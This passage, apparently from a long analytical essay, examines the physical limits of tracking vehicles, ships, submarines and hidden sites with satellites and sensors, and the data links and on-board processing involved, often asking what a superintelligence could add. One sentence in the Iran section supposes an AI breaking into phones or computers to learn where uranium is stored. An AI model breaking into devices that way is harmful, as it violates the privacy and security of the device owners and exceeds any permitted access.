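A SAR image shows where things were over a few seconds. To follow traffic, a satellite needs moving-target radar (GMTI), which detects vehicles by the frequency shift of their echoes. The frequency rises slightly when a vehicle is approaching and falls slightly when it is receding.

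The satellite's own speed makes the shift hard to measure. Ground at the front of the radar beam approaches the satellite a little faster than ground at the back, so even motionless ground returns a spread of frequencies. At the 3 cm wavelength used in the 2007 study, still ground in the beam of a 16 m antenna can have the same shift as a vehicle moving at up to about 7 m a second, so the echo of a truck moving at 5 m a second is lost among the echoes from the ground. A 25 m antenna makes a narrower beam and lowers the limit to about 4.4 m a second. Only a vehicle's motion towards or away from the satellite adds to the shift, so a parked truck adds none, and a fast truck crossing the beam sideways may also escape detection.

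Software can help radar detect some of the slower vehicles. A radar with several receiving sections can compare their signals, estimate the statistical pattern of echoes from the ground, and subtract it. Under the Congressional Budget Office's cautious assumption about how well this would work, its fleets with 16 m antennas could detect a vehicle moving at 5 m a second in North Korea only 1 to 7 percent of the time. If the processing reached its theoretical limit, the fleets in the study could do so 17 to 64 percent of the time. Better processing alone could therefore improve detection more than a large increase in the number of satellites. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite later demonstrated such gains, using new algorithms to detect passenger vehicles moving at only 8 km an hour, or 2.2 m a second.

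Even perfect processing would not fill the gaps between passes. In the office's simulation, the 21-satellite fleet tracked a single vehicle for less than four minutes on average before losing it or confusing it with another. The office concluded that none of its fleets could practically track individual vehicles, though they could report the movements of large military units. The simulation was simple, with vehicles moving at random among others that looked the same, so a superintelligence could do better by using the road network and the shape of each vehicle's echo. But it would still have to guess which way a vehicle turned while no satellite was in range.

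### The constellations of 2026

The United States is now building fleets much larger than those in the 2007 study. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, launched the first satellites of a new low-orbit fleet in 2024. The fleet was operational and exceeding expectations by April 2026, according to NRO (2026). The agency's principal deputy director spoke of "unprecedented levels of persistence". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* put the fleet's size at nearly 200 satellites, carrying equipment for imaging, communications and other tasks.

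The NRO does not publish how many of its 200 satellites take pictures. If all of them carried cameras with a 15 km swath, the fleet would need nearly seven hours to map the Earth. If they were randomly spaced at an altitude of 500 km, at least one would be within reach of a chosen place about half of the time. Such a fleet could check selected sites often, but it could not watch the rest of the Earth continuously.

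The fleet is also the foundation for a planned ground moving target indicator (GMTI) system, which is to replace radar aircraft that the US Air Force has retired. The system's size will depend on how often users need to look at their targets, an NRO official said in Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says*. In 2025, a general said the first real GMTI satellites would fly within a year, but a Space Force spokesperson corrected this to 2028 (Breaking Defense, 2025). Satellites launched before then could "enable" the mission but were built mainly for other purposes.

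Plans for tracking aircraft from space have moved faster. An airliner flies at about 250 m a second, so its echo is much easier than a truck's to separate from the ground's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Gives SpaceX $4.2B for Satellites to Track Airborne Targets*, the Space Force gave SpaceX a $4.16 billion contract on 29 May 2026 for a constellation due by 2028, but did not announce the number of satellites. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Awards More Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Contracts* reports three further contracts worth $615 million. Coverage will begin with particular regions. On 31 July 2026, the Space Force set up a squadron to deliver the data, according to Ayre (2026), *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*.

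### Ships that nobody was tracking

Ships are a good test of what satellites can reveal when they look infrequently. Many vessels broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system for avoiding collisions, and anyone can buy or download the records. But the rules do not require every vessel to use AIS, and crews can switch it off. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues set out to count the ships missing from the public record in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024).

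The researchers used radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, taken from 2017 to 2021, with a resolution of about 20 m. The images covered more than 15 percent of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where over three-quarters of industrial activity at sea takes place. A program compared each pixel with the water around it and flagged the far brighter ones. Metal ships stand out so well against the sea that the threshold could be 14 to 24 standard deviations above the average, while a search for trucks on wet asphalt might have to use 2 to 4. Neural networks then rejected false detections, estimated each ship's length, and used its size and surroundings to predict whether it was fishing. The researchers then matched the ships with 53 billion AIS positions.

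Between 72 and 76 percent of the mapped industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as were 21 to 30 percent of other vessels. In AIS records, Europe and Asia had appeared to have similar amounts of fishing, but the radar images showed 70 percent of fishing vessels in Asia. The images also showed the densest fishing fleet in the world, off the western coast of the Korean Peninsula, with about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. In the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, one of the best-monitored marine reserves, the researchers found an average of more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week.

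Vessels missing from public tracking may have been operating legally, and some governments may have known about them. Some had no duty to broadcast, some sailed where satellites receive AIS signals poorly, and some may have reported to private government systems. Even so, most of the world's industrial fishing fleet had been absent from the maps that researchers and the public relied on. The study found these ships in existing satellite images by using a good method and enough computing power, and a more capable AI would bring both to every other image archive.

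The method detected more than 95 percent of vessels longer than 50 m and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 m, but the rate fell steeply below 25 m. The images did not cover most of the open ocean. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, had used radar to search further out to sea for vessels that fish with long lines of baited hooks. They estimated that vessels without AIS accounted for about 35 percent of this fishing north of Madagascar, but only 10 percent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

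Paolo and colleagues could not follow a ship that did not broadcast its position. The two Sentinel-1 satellites imaged a typical stretch of coast about once every six days, and a ship sailing at 10 knots can travel nearly 2,700 km in that time. Images six days apart were enough to count the fleet, because averaging the number of ships across many images gives a good estimate even if the ships are different each time. A coastguard trying to arrest a particular crew would need a much more recent position.

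## What water, rock and roofs hide

Radar satellites were able to count the world's fishing fleet because a steel ship on the surface reflects microwaves far better than the water around it. They could not have counted submarines 100 m down, because their microwaves penetrate only about 2 mm of seawater. Rock blocks nearly everything a satellite can record, and even a thin metal roof blocks light and radar. To learn what is behind such a barrier, an observer has to find a signal that passes through it, get a sensor to the other side, or study what goes in and out.

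### Light, radio and sound in seawater

Seawater conducts electricity because it contains dissolved salt. When a radio wave enters the water, its electric field drives currents that turn the wave's energy into heat. The skin depth is the distance over which the wave loses 63 percent of its strength. At frequencies up to about a billion hertz, the skin depth in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. Light fades because water molecules absorb the red part within a few metres, and plankton and silt absorb or scatter much of the rest.

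| Signal | Distance over which it loses 63 percent of its strength |
|---|---|
| Radio at 76 hertz | 29 m |
| Radio at 10,000 hertz | 2.5 m |
| Radio at 1 million hertz | 25 cm |
| Satellite radar at 10 billion hertz | 2 mm |
| Blue light in the clearest ocean | about 50 m |
| Blue light in cloudier water | about 10 m |

The losses compound with distance. A 10,000-hertz signal crosses 40 skin depths to reach a submarine 100 m down and arrives with only a few billionths of a billionth of its original strength. The US Navy used to send orders to deep submarines at 76 hertz, but this required antennas tens of kilometres long, and a message of a few letters took several minutes.

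Blue lasers do better in clear water. If an aircraft shines one at a submarine 100 m down, about 2 percent of the light makes it there and back, before counting the loss from spreading. In the cloudier water, the figure is about two billionths. If the submarine dives to 300 m, only about six millionths of the light returns, even in the clearest water.

Water absorbs very little sound at low frequencies. A 100-hertz hum, typical of rotating machinery, loses about a tenth of a percent of its energy to absorption in each kilometre. The loss is about a quarter at 10,000 hertz and more than 99.9 percent at 100,000 hertz. Light and radio reach between a few centimetres and 100 metres in water, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands, so navies search for submarines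 mainly by listening.

### The sonar equation

Passive sonar listens with underwater microphones, called hydrophones, and sends out no sound of its own. Engineers predict whether it will detect a submarine by adding and subtracting decibels, a scale on which every 10 units stand for a tenfold change in power:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

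The source level is how loud the submarine is 1 m away, and the transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones. The noise level covers all other sound in the sea, such as ships, wind and breaking waves. Array gain is the benefit of combining many hydrophones, which lets a computer favour sound from one direction. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the noise before the computer reports it. When the signal excess is zero, the computer detects the submarine about half the time.

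According to Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a Chinese source from the early 2000s put the source level of China's Type 094 missile submarine at 120 decibels. If, for illustration, the noise level is 70 decibels, the array gain 20 and the threshold 10, hydrophones can detect a submarine this loud until its sound has weakened by 60 decibels. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions weakens by that much within 1 km. A submarine 20 decibels louder would be detectable out to 10 km, and an extra 6 decibels of background noise would halve either range.

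Shipbuilders make submarines quieter by isolating the machinery from the hull and designing propellers that make less noise. Stefanick writes that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines, even though sonar and signal processing have improved. He expects future designs to shorten these ranges only slightly, because beyond a certain point extra quieting makes no tactical difference. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

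A superintelligence might try to recover 20 decibels with better processing. In principle, it could do this by combining 100 times as many hydrophones or, if the submarine's sound resembles random noise, by listening for 10,000 times as long. But one minute of listening would then become a week, during which a submarine moving at 5 knots travels about 1,500 km. The moving water also scrambles the sound, which limits what either method can gain. An AI could do better by learning the sound of a particular submarine's machinery, or by modelling the water well enough to undo some of the scrambling. Stefanick thinks that techniques for undoing the scrambling are unlikely to make up for the trend towards quieter submarines.

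Sound also seldom travels through the sea in a straight line. It moves faster in warm water and under high pressure, and it bends towards water where it moves more slowly. In much of the ocean, sound slows with depth for about the first kilometre as the water gets colder, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound that starts near the depth where it travels slowest keeps bending back towards that depth and can cross an ocean. Sound from a ship's sonar near the surface often bends downwards and leaves a shadow zone it does not reach. A submarine in that zone can escape detection even when it is only a few kilometres from the ship.

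The speed of sound in seawater depends on temperature and salt content, so a warming ocean will change how far sound carries. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares simulations for 1970–1999 and 2070–2099 in six areas. Submarines could become significantly harder to detect in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic and moderately harder to detect in three other areas. Detection changed little near Tenerife and in the South China Sea.

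Active sonar can detect even a quiet submarine, because it sends out a pulse and listens for the echo from the hull. As with radar, the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, because the sound spreads on both legs of the trip. The pulse weakens only with the square of the distance on its way out, so the submarine can usually detect the sonar long before the sonar detects it, and can steer away. Coatings on the hull also absorb part of the pulse. The early warning helps less against hundreds of scattered transmitters, since the submarine may have nowhere to go that is out of their range.

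### How many sensors an ocean needs

The oceans cover 361 million square kilometres. Dividing that by the area of a circle around each hydrophone array gives the number of arrays needed to cover them. The table uses the same noise, gain and threshold as the example above.

| Submarine's source level | Detection range | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 154 decibels | 50 km | 46,000 |
| 140 decibels | 10 km | 1.15 million |
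| 130 decibels | 3.2 km | 11.5 million |
| 120 decibels | 1 km | 115 million |

Every 10 decibels of quieting multiplies the number of sensors needed by ten. The sensors' detection circles also have to overlap to leave no gaps, which adds at least another 21 percent. False alarms grow with the network. If each of 1.15 million sensors tested its data once a minute and gave a false alarm one time in a million, the network would report about 1,650 false submarines a day, while the world has only a few dozen missile submarines.

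An attacker only has to cover the waters where its target's submarines patrol. American missile submarines can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of open water, but Stefanick explains that Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", protected seas close to home. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, so about 11,000 sensors with a range of 10 km could cover it. But those sensors would lie where Chinese ships, aircraft and mines are most concentrated, and China could install and maintain its own sensors there much more easily.

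Fewer sensors are needed if they can move. Suppose 1,000 underwater drones, each with a detection range of 10 km, travel at 10 km an hour through 30 million square kilometres of ocean. Together they sweep an area of that size in about six days. But a submarine may move into water they have already swept, so if the drones and the submarine move at random, the chance of finding it in six days is about 63 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 19 days, or about six months if the submarine is quiet enough to cut the detection range to 1 km.

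Physics therefore allows a large drone fleet to find submarines. The drones would also have to follow each submarine they found, because an attacker who wants to disarm a country needs to know where all its weapons are at the same time.

An attacker can track a submarine more easily by starting from a known position. Stefanick assumes that satellites can detect submarines in port and on the surface, so an attacker could wait outside the port and try to follow one out to sea. To counter this, the defender escorts its submarines to the place where they dive. An attacker could also try to fix a beacon to the hull, but Stefanick considers this very unlikely to work, because the defender can guard the submarine and send robots to inspect it. The defender could also find any beacon strong enough for the attacker to locate.

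City St George's describes how internet cables already on the seabed can work as very long microphones. The technique, called distributed acoustic sensing, sends laser light down a cable's optical fibres and measures tiny changes in strain. The world has about 1.4 million km of undersea cable. Even if all of it could detect a submarine 10 km away on either side, it would cover at most 8 percent of the ocean. That could still matter at a narrow strait or on a route that submarines have to cross.

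### Wakes, magnetism and gravity

A submerged submarine makes sound and also pushes water aside as it moves. A missile submarine can be about 170 m long and 13 m wide. Radar satellites cannot detect the hull, but they can record changes in the roughness of the sea surface above it.

The waves that a moving submarine raises on the surface weaken rapidly as it goes deeper, especially at low speed. At 20 knots and a depth of 100 m, the longest of these waves keep about a ten-thousandth of the strength they would have if the submarine were just below the surface. At 5 knots and the same depth, the fraction has more than 60 zeros after the decimal point, which is too small for any radar to measure.

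A slow submarine also leaves a turbulent wake and can set off internal waves, which travel along the boundary between warm and cold layers of the sea. These can cause weak surface currents that change the roughness of the surface. Stefanick reports evidence that radar can detect such effects in certain conditions, but found no evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow missile submarines. Tides and currents raise internal waves all the time, so the observer has to distinguish the submarine's waves from many similar ones. A capable AI could probably do this better than existing software, but only when a trace of the wake reaches the surface.

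A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Water hardly weakens this distortion, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance. If a submarine changes the field by 1 nanotesla at 300 m, about one part in 50,000 of the Earth's field, then at 3 km the change is a thousandth of a nanotesla, or about one part in 50 million.

Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields very precisely from their effect on atoms. An object's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Even that gain is hard to get, because solar activity and the movement of salt water through the Earth's field cause magnetic changes much larger than a thousandth of a nanotesla. A more sensitive instrument also records this background more precisely. Extra sensors nearby can measure some of it so that a computer can subtract it.

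Quantum sensors can also measure gravity, but they are little help in finding submarines. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so from a distance its gravitational pull is almost exactly the same as that water's would be.

### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Experts disagree about whether all this will keep submarines hidden. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University panel including Bradbury and Bainbridge judged that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. During the Cold War, Western navies made their submarines many times harder to detect by sound. The panel expected countermeasures in the 2050s to achieve much less, reducing the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

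The panel used software from the intelligence community that combines probability judgements when data are poor or speculative. The panel assessed broad areas of science instead of particular devices, which makes its forecast hard to check against the physics of any one sensor. This approach has an advantage for a 30-year forecast, though, because a review of known sensors leaves out any not yet invented.

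In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, an improvement he called "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick's forecast, which covers the next 20 years and beyond, rests on a similar view of the sensors and on the argument that the defender can use new technology more easily near its own coast.

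Others expect change much sooner. Asia Times reports that David Stupples of City St George's has suggested the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. The same article cites Chinese claims that a new system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the submarines' signatures. In testimony on China's Transparent Oceans initiative, Horowitz (2026) warned that his conclusions were tentative because so little information is public.

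For today's sensors, the physics supports Stefanick and Sanchez. A superintelligence could shorten the decades of research that these forecasts allow for, and it might find a signal that nobody has considered. But it would still have to put the sensors in the water, and a defender with similar AI could design quieter submarines and better decoys.

### Twelve years looking for one aircraft

A wrecked aircraft on the seabed can be very hard to find, even though it stays still and nobody is hiding it. Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Satellite data suggested that it had flown on for hours and crashed in the southern Indian Ocean. Australia, China and Malaysia scanned about 120,000 square kilometres of seabed without finding the main wreckage, and stopped in January 2017 (Edwards, 2026, *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes*).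 The marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched again in 2018 and also failed to find it.

In 2025, the company moved to a new zone of 15,000 square kilometres, using underwater drones that can dive to 6,000 m. AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026) reports that a phase of the search ended on 23 January 2026 with no confirmed trace of the wreck. The company had covered roughly half the zone, leaving about 7,429 square kilometres unsearched, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026). It resumed on 6 December 2026 and plans to work for 60 days in total, depending on the weather. Malaysia will pay it $70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise, according to Schuler's *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (2026).

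The search is slow because fine detail requires high-frequency sound, which water absorbs quickly. *Surface-based sonar system could rapidly map the ocean floor at high resolution* (Tantillo, 2024) reports that an underwater drone close to the seabed records details of a metre or less and covers about 8 square kilometres an hour, while a ship on the surface covers more than 50 times as much. But each pixel of the ship's map is the size of a football field, so the map could easily miss an airliner.

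One drone covering 8 square kilometres an hour nonstop would need 39 days for the rest of the MH370 zone and more than 5,000 years for the whole ocean floor. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are developing a faster system, in which about 20 small vessels combine their sonars into an array hundreds of metres wide. They aim to cover the seabed at 50 times a drone's rate and with 100 times a ship's resolution. At that rate, 100 arrays could map the ocean floor in about a year. They have tested an 8 m array in Boston Harbor and a prototype vessel, but not the full system in the deep ocean.

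Knowing where to look can save far more time than faster sonar. When the submersible Titan disappeared in June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, searchers knew roughly where it had been diving, and a remotely operated vehicle found the debris four days later. A more capable AI might be able to estimate MH370's crash site more accurately from the satellite signals and the debris that washed ashore, but if those clues fit many sites, someone would still have to search the seabed.

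### Tunnels and roofs

Rock blocks light, and radar pulses from the surface usually fade within metres in wet clay or tens of metres in dry rock. Other signals pass through, but most require nearby sensors.

A tunnel slightly weakens gravity above it, because air has replaced denser rock. Directly above a long tunnel 10 m wide and 100 m deep, the difference is about three parts in 100 million. A good portable instrument can measure that, although natural variations in the rock may hide it. At a satellite 500 km up, the effect of a 1 km length of the tunnel is about five million times weaker. The observer therefore has to carry the instrument over the site, and the owner may refuse access.

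Seismometers can pick up blasting and digging, sometimes from many kilometres away. A finished tunnel makes much less noise, and mapping it usually requires an array of sensors on the ground above.

Heat takes about three years to spread through 10 m of rock and about 300 years through 100 m, so a thermal camera cannot detect a deep workshop by the warmth of the ground above it. But the workshop has to get rid of its heat, and the camera may detect warm air at a ventilation shaft. Satellites can also record entrances, power lines, heaps of excavated rock and trucks.

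Roofs are far thinner, and a heated building may look warmer from above than an empty one. A thermal image shows that something is giving off heat, but seldom identifies it. Phones and cameras already inside the building can reveal much more.

### Iran's missing uranium

Iran's nuclear programme shows how much an observer can lose track of without access. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade, which is roughly 90 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. A year later, the agency could not state the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched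 uranium stockpile. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge".

Satellites were still useful for observing things outdoors. The agency used commercial images to identify damage to buildings at Natanz, Bushehr and Khondab after further attacks in 2026. It also saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. Not counting containers, the 440.9 kg would take up only about 130 litres as solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound Iran uses for enrichment. The uranium gives off weak gamma rays, but air alone stops nearly all of them within a few hundred metres.

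The inspectors have also lost track of a whole factory. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, assessed that the plant was to be inside the tunnel complex. As of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

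In March 2026, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. Intelligence services may know more because, unlike the IAEA's inspectors, they can use informants and intercepted calls. If someone had mentioned the uranium's location on a connected phone or computer, an AI that broke into the device might learn it without a sensor that works through rock.

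## Moving and analysing the data

A picture of a tunnel entrance is useless until it reaches a person or computer that can interpret it. In the example of the truck on a country road, replacing the analyst with an AI would cut the search area from about 2,800 to 1,250 square kilometres. Keeping the analyst but adding a permanent link to the satellite would cut it to about 710, and making both changes would cut it to about 80.

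### The limit on any link

In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which a noisy link can carry data without errors. For a link with steady random noise, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives it as:

capacity = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

Capacity is in bits per second, and bandwidth is the width of the range of frequencies the link uses, in hertz. The logarithm appears because a signal carries bits by taking one of several distinguishable forms. Each extra bit doubles the number of forms needed, and the receiver can tell twice as many forms apart only if the signal has about twice the power. Doubling the power therefore adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth.

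The table starts from a radio link with 1 gigahertz of bandwidth and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise. A wider band lets in more noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls if the signal power stays the same.

| Change to the link | Capacity (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| Twice the power | 7.7 |
| 1,000 times the power | 16.6 |
| Twice the spectrum, same power | 11.3 |
| Ten times the spectrum, same power | 34.6 |
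| Ten times the spectrum and ten times the power | 66.6 |

The transmitter would need about a billion billion times as much power to reach 66.6 gigabits without any other change. Extra power helps more on very weak links, where the signal is far below the noise and doubling the power nearly doubles the capacity.

Radio spectrum is scarce because many users share it. According to Xinhua's *China's satellite networks gain new high-speed communication solution* (2026), this limits satellite radio links to about 10 gigabits a second. Operators can get around this by reusing the same frequencies in many narrow beams pointed at different places, which is how an internet constellation reaches a very large total data rate.

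Laser light offers far more spectrum than radio. The band that fibre-optic cables mostly use, around a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, is more than 4,000 gigahertz wide. A laser beam also spreads much less than a radio beam from an antenna of the same size, so more of the power reaches the receiver and a jammer outside the beam has little effect.

NASA's TBIRD, a satellite small enough to carry by hand, sent data to the ground at 200 gigabits a second and delivered 4.8 terabytes in one pass, according to *Optical Ground Stations for Space Communications* (2026). Its laser system used two off-the-shelf transceivers made for fibre-optic cables, according to *Qualification pathways for Photonic Integrated Circuits in Astrophotonic Space Missions* (2026). A Chinese satellite reached 120 gigabits a second, and its longest link lasted 108 seconds, according to the Aerospace Information Research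 Institute's *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (2026).

Engineers have reached higher data rates on the ground. Dochhan, Richerzhagen and colleagues (2020), in *13.16 Tbit/s Free-space Optical Transmission*, sent 54 colours of laser light at once through turbulent air and reached 13 terabits a second. In December 2026, the Chinese institute announced a link of 1 terabit a second. Jiang (2026) reports in *China posts highest data rate in ground-based laser communication test* that both ends were on the ground. The institute plans to put such terminals on satellites next.

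Clouds block lasers, so an operator needs ground stations in several climates. If each of five stations has clear skies half the time, and their weather is independent, at least one is clear 97 percent of the time. The head of the Chinese ground station told Xinhua that radio suits urgent data and lasers suit very large volumes that can wait.

### A picture of all the land on Earth

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. With pixels 30 cm across, one picture of it all contains about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ pixels. Detectors usually record 10 or more bits for each pixel, but compression can reduce this to about one bit with modest losses. A new picture every ten minutes then produces 2.8 terabits a second, and a new picture every second produces 1,700 terabits a second.

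The total capacity of SpaceX's Starlink passed 600 terabits a second by the end of 2025, according to om.co's *The Rocket That Runs on Broadband* (2026). The table compares the two loads with that figure and with single links. Its last row applies the mapping formula to satellites that each image a strip 15 km wide, and assumes that their cameras run all the time.

| | Picture every ten minutes | Picture every second |
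|---|---|---|
| Data rate | 2.8 terabits/s | 1.7 petabits/s |
| Share of Starlink's capacity | 0.5% | 280% |
| Laser links at 200 gigabits/s | 14 | 8,300 |
| Radio links at 10 gigabits/s | 280 | 165,000 |
| Camera satellites | 8,100 | 4.9 million |

Existing technology could therefore send the ten-minute picture to the ground. Each camera satellite would produce about 1.2 gigabits a second while over land, or about 240 gigabytes per orbit. A radio running at 10 gigabits a second could send down an orbit's data in a little over three minutes, and a laser like TBIRD's could do it in about ten seconds.

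For such a satellite, waiting for a ground station is a bigger problem than the volume of data. A satellite 450 to 600 km up is above the horizon at any one point on the ground for at most 10 to 12 minutes of its 95-minute orbit, according to *The Capella Program* (2023), a proposal for a network of radio telescopes in space. A picture taken just after the satellite leaves its only station can wait well over an hour to be sent down, while the truck drives 80 km.

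Relay satellites remove most of this wait. Starlink's *Progress 2025* reports that more than 24,000 lasers link the company's satellites. In summer 2025, SpaceX tested a smaller laser terminal that other companies can fit to their own satellites. Two of these terminals sent more than 25 gigabits a second into the network, about 20 times what one of the camera satellites would need. Light takes less than a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world, so the picture could reach an analyst almost at once.

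Communications satellites can carry far more data than they could in the late 1990s. Fetter and Sankaran give 10 megabits a second for each satellite of Iridium, a phone constellation from that period, and 20 gigabits a second for a Starlink satellite. SpaceX designed its third-generation Starlink satellites to carry 1 terabit a second each, and launched the first 26 on 28 September 2026. Their combined 26 terabits a second is a design figure, not a measurement, according to CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*. A second batch of 26 was healthy in orbit by mid-November, according to TecStudio's *SpaceX confirma que 26 novos satélites Starlink V3 estão saudáveis* (2026).

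At 26 per launch, 64 launches could carry enough Starlink satellites for the once-a-second picture. *Starlink V3 deployment begins* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects the finished network to have more than 100 times the bandwidth of the present one, which would be at least 35 times what that picture needs. An observer would still lack the 4.9 million camera satellites, so the shortage of cameras is a much bigger obstacle to watching the whole Earth from low orbit than the shortage of links.

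### A camera that recorded too much

A single camera on an aircraft circling over one town can produce more data than the aircraft's link can carry. Around 2010, DARPA and the defence company BAE Systems built ARGUS-IS, an airborne camera made of 368 image sensors of the type used in mobile phones. Together they recorded 1.8 billion pixels per frame. With each pixel covering a 15 cm square of ground, one frame covered about 40 square kilometres.

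At 12 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel, the camera produced about 260 gigabits of raw data a second. The aircraft's radio link carried 274 megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of that. Even at one bit per pixel, the full video would have needed about 80 times the link's capacity.

The engineers put a computer on the aircraft and sent down only parts of the picture. Operators on the ground could open at least 65 video windows, each 640 by 480 pixels, anywhere in the scene. A window could stay on one building or follow a car automatically. Together, 65 windows contained about 20 million pixels, or 1.1 percent of the frame. At one bit per pixel, they needed about 240 megabits a second, which the downlink could just carry. The computer also looked for moving vehicles across the whole scene, which helped the operators decide where to put the windows.

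This worked well for targeted surveillance. The camera also captured people outside the windows, but nobody on the ground could watch them live. Studying them later required a saved recording, and a full day of raw data would fill about 2.8 petabytes.

Links from aircraft have improved since then. In a test described in ESA's *World first gigabit per second laser link between aircraft and geostationary satellite*, an Airbus terminal sent 2.6 gigabits a second from an aircraft over France for several minutes without errors. That is nearly ten times the capacity of the ARGUS-IS link and enough for more than 600 windows, but only 1 percent of the camera's raw data.

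### Processing in orbit

Satellites can use the same method. With on-board processing, a satellite analyses its pictures itself and sends down only the results. A satellite searching for ships might work like this:

1. The camera records a scene 15 km square, which contains 2.5 billion pixels.
2. A computer corrects the brightness of the pixels, cuts the scene into tiles and discards those that show only cloud.
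3. A small neural network gives each remaining tile a score for how likely it is to contain a ship.
4. For tiles above a threshold, the computer works out the ship's position from the satellite's own position and the direction of the camera.
5. The satellite sends a short message with each ship's position, length and heading, and perhaps a small picture of it.

At one bit per pixel, the full scene takes 2.5 billion bits. If it contains 100 ships and the satellite sends a 1,000-bit message about each, it sends only 100,000 bits, 1/25,000 of the full scene. Adding a 10,000-bit picture of each ship brings the total to 1.1 million bits, still about 2,300 times smaller than the full scene. The 1,000-bit messages can go through almost any radio, even one too weak to carry pictures.

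Satellite operators still usually send all their pictures to the ground for analysis (Nield, 2026, *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*). But several satellites have recently run AI models in orbit. In July 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested a small satellite, CogniSAT-6, that tilted forward to photograph the ground ahead of it. An AI processor from the Irish company Ubotica identified the clouds in that picture, and the satellite calculated where to point its camera to avoid them. The process took less than 90 seconds and involved no human. Ubotica has since demonstrated a satellite that schedules its own observations for maritime surveillance (SatNews, 2026, *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*).

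In 2026, Loft Orbital ran Gemma 3, a Google model that handles both pictures and text, on its satellite YAM-9. The model classified objects such as infrastructure at the edge of wild land without the satellite having to send the raw pictures down (Lysenko, 2026, *Технологический прорыв*). Loft Orbital's head of AI suggested that such a satellite could patrol borders around the clock and report suspicious events. A general model of this kind matters for surveillance because an operator can ask it a new question in words instead of training and uploading a new network.

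Radar images are harder to make in orbit because a computer must first combine thousands of echoes. The Japanese company Synspective plans to try this on partner satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites*. Electricity may soon be less of an obstacle. SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) reports that SpaceX has announced satellites with 250 kilowatts of power and on-board computing.

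A serious drawback of on-board processing is that nobody can search a picture the satellite has deleted. Paolo and colleagues found the world's untracked fishing fleet in radar images that were years old, using a method that did not exist when the satellites took the first of them. If those satellites had sent down only lists of ships that an older program recognised, the researchers would have had no images to reanalyse. An AI smarter than a human analyst would lose more from deletion, because it could have extracted more from the same picture.

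A satellite can reduce the loss by keeping its pictures for a while. One of the camera satellites described above would record about 3.7 terabytes a day, so 26 terabytes of storage would let it keep each picture for a week before deleting it. If an analyst learned on Friday that a certain warehouse mattered, the satellite could send down the pictures it had taken of that warehouse since Monday.

### What it costs to watch the video

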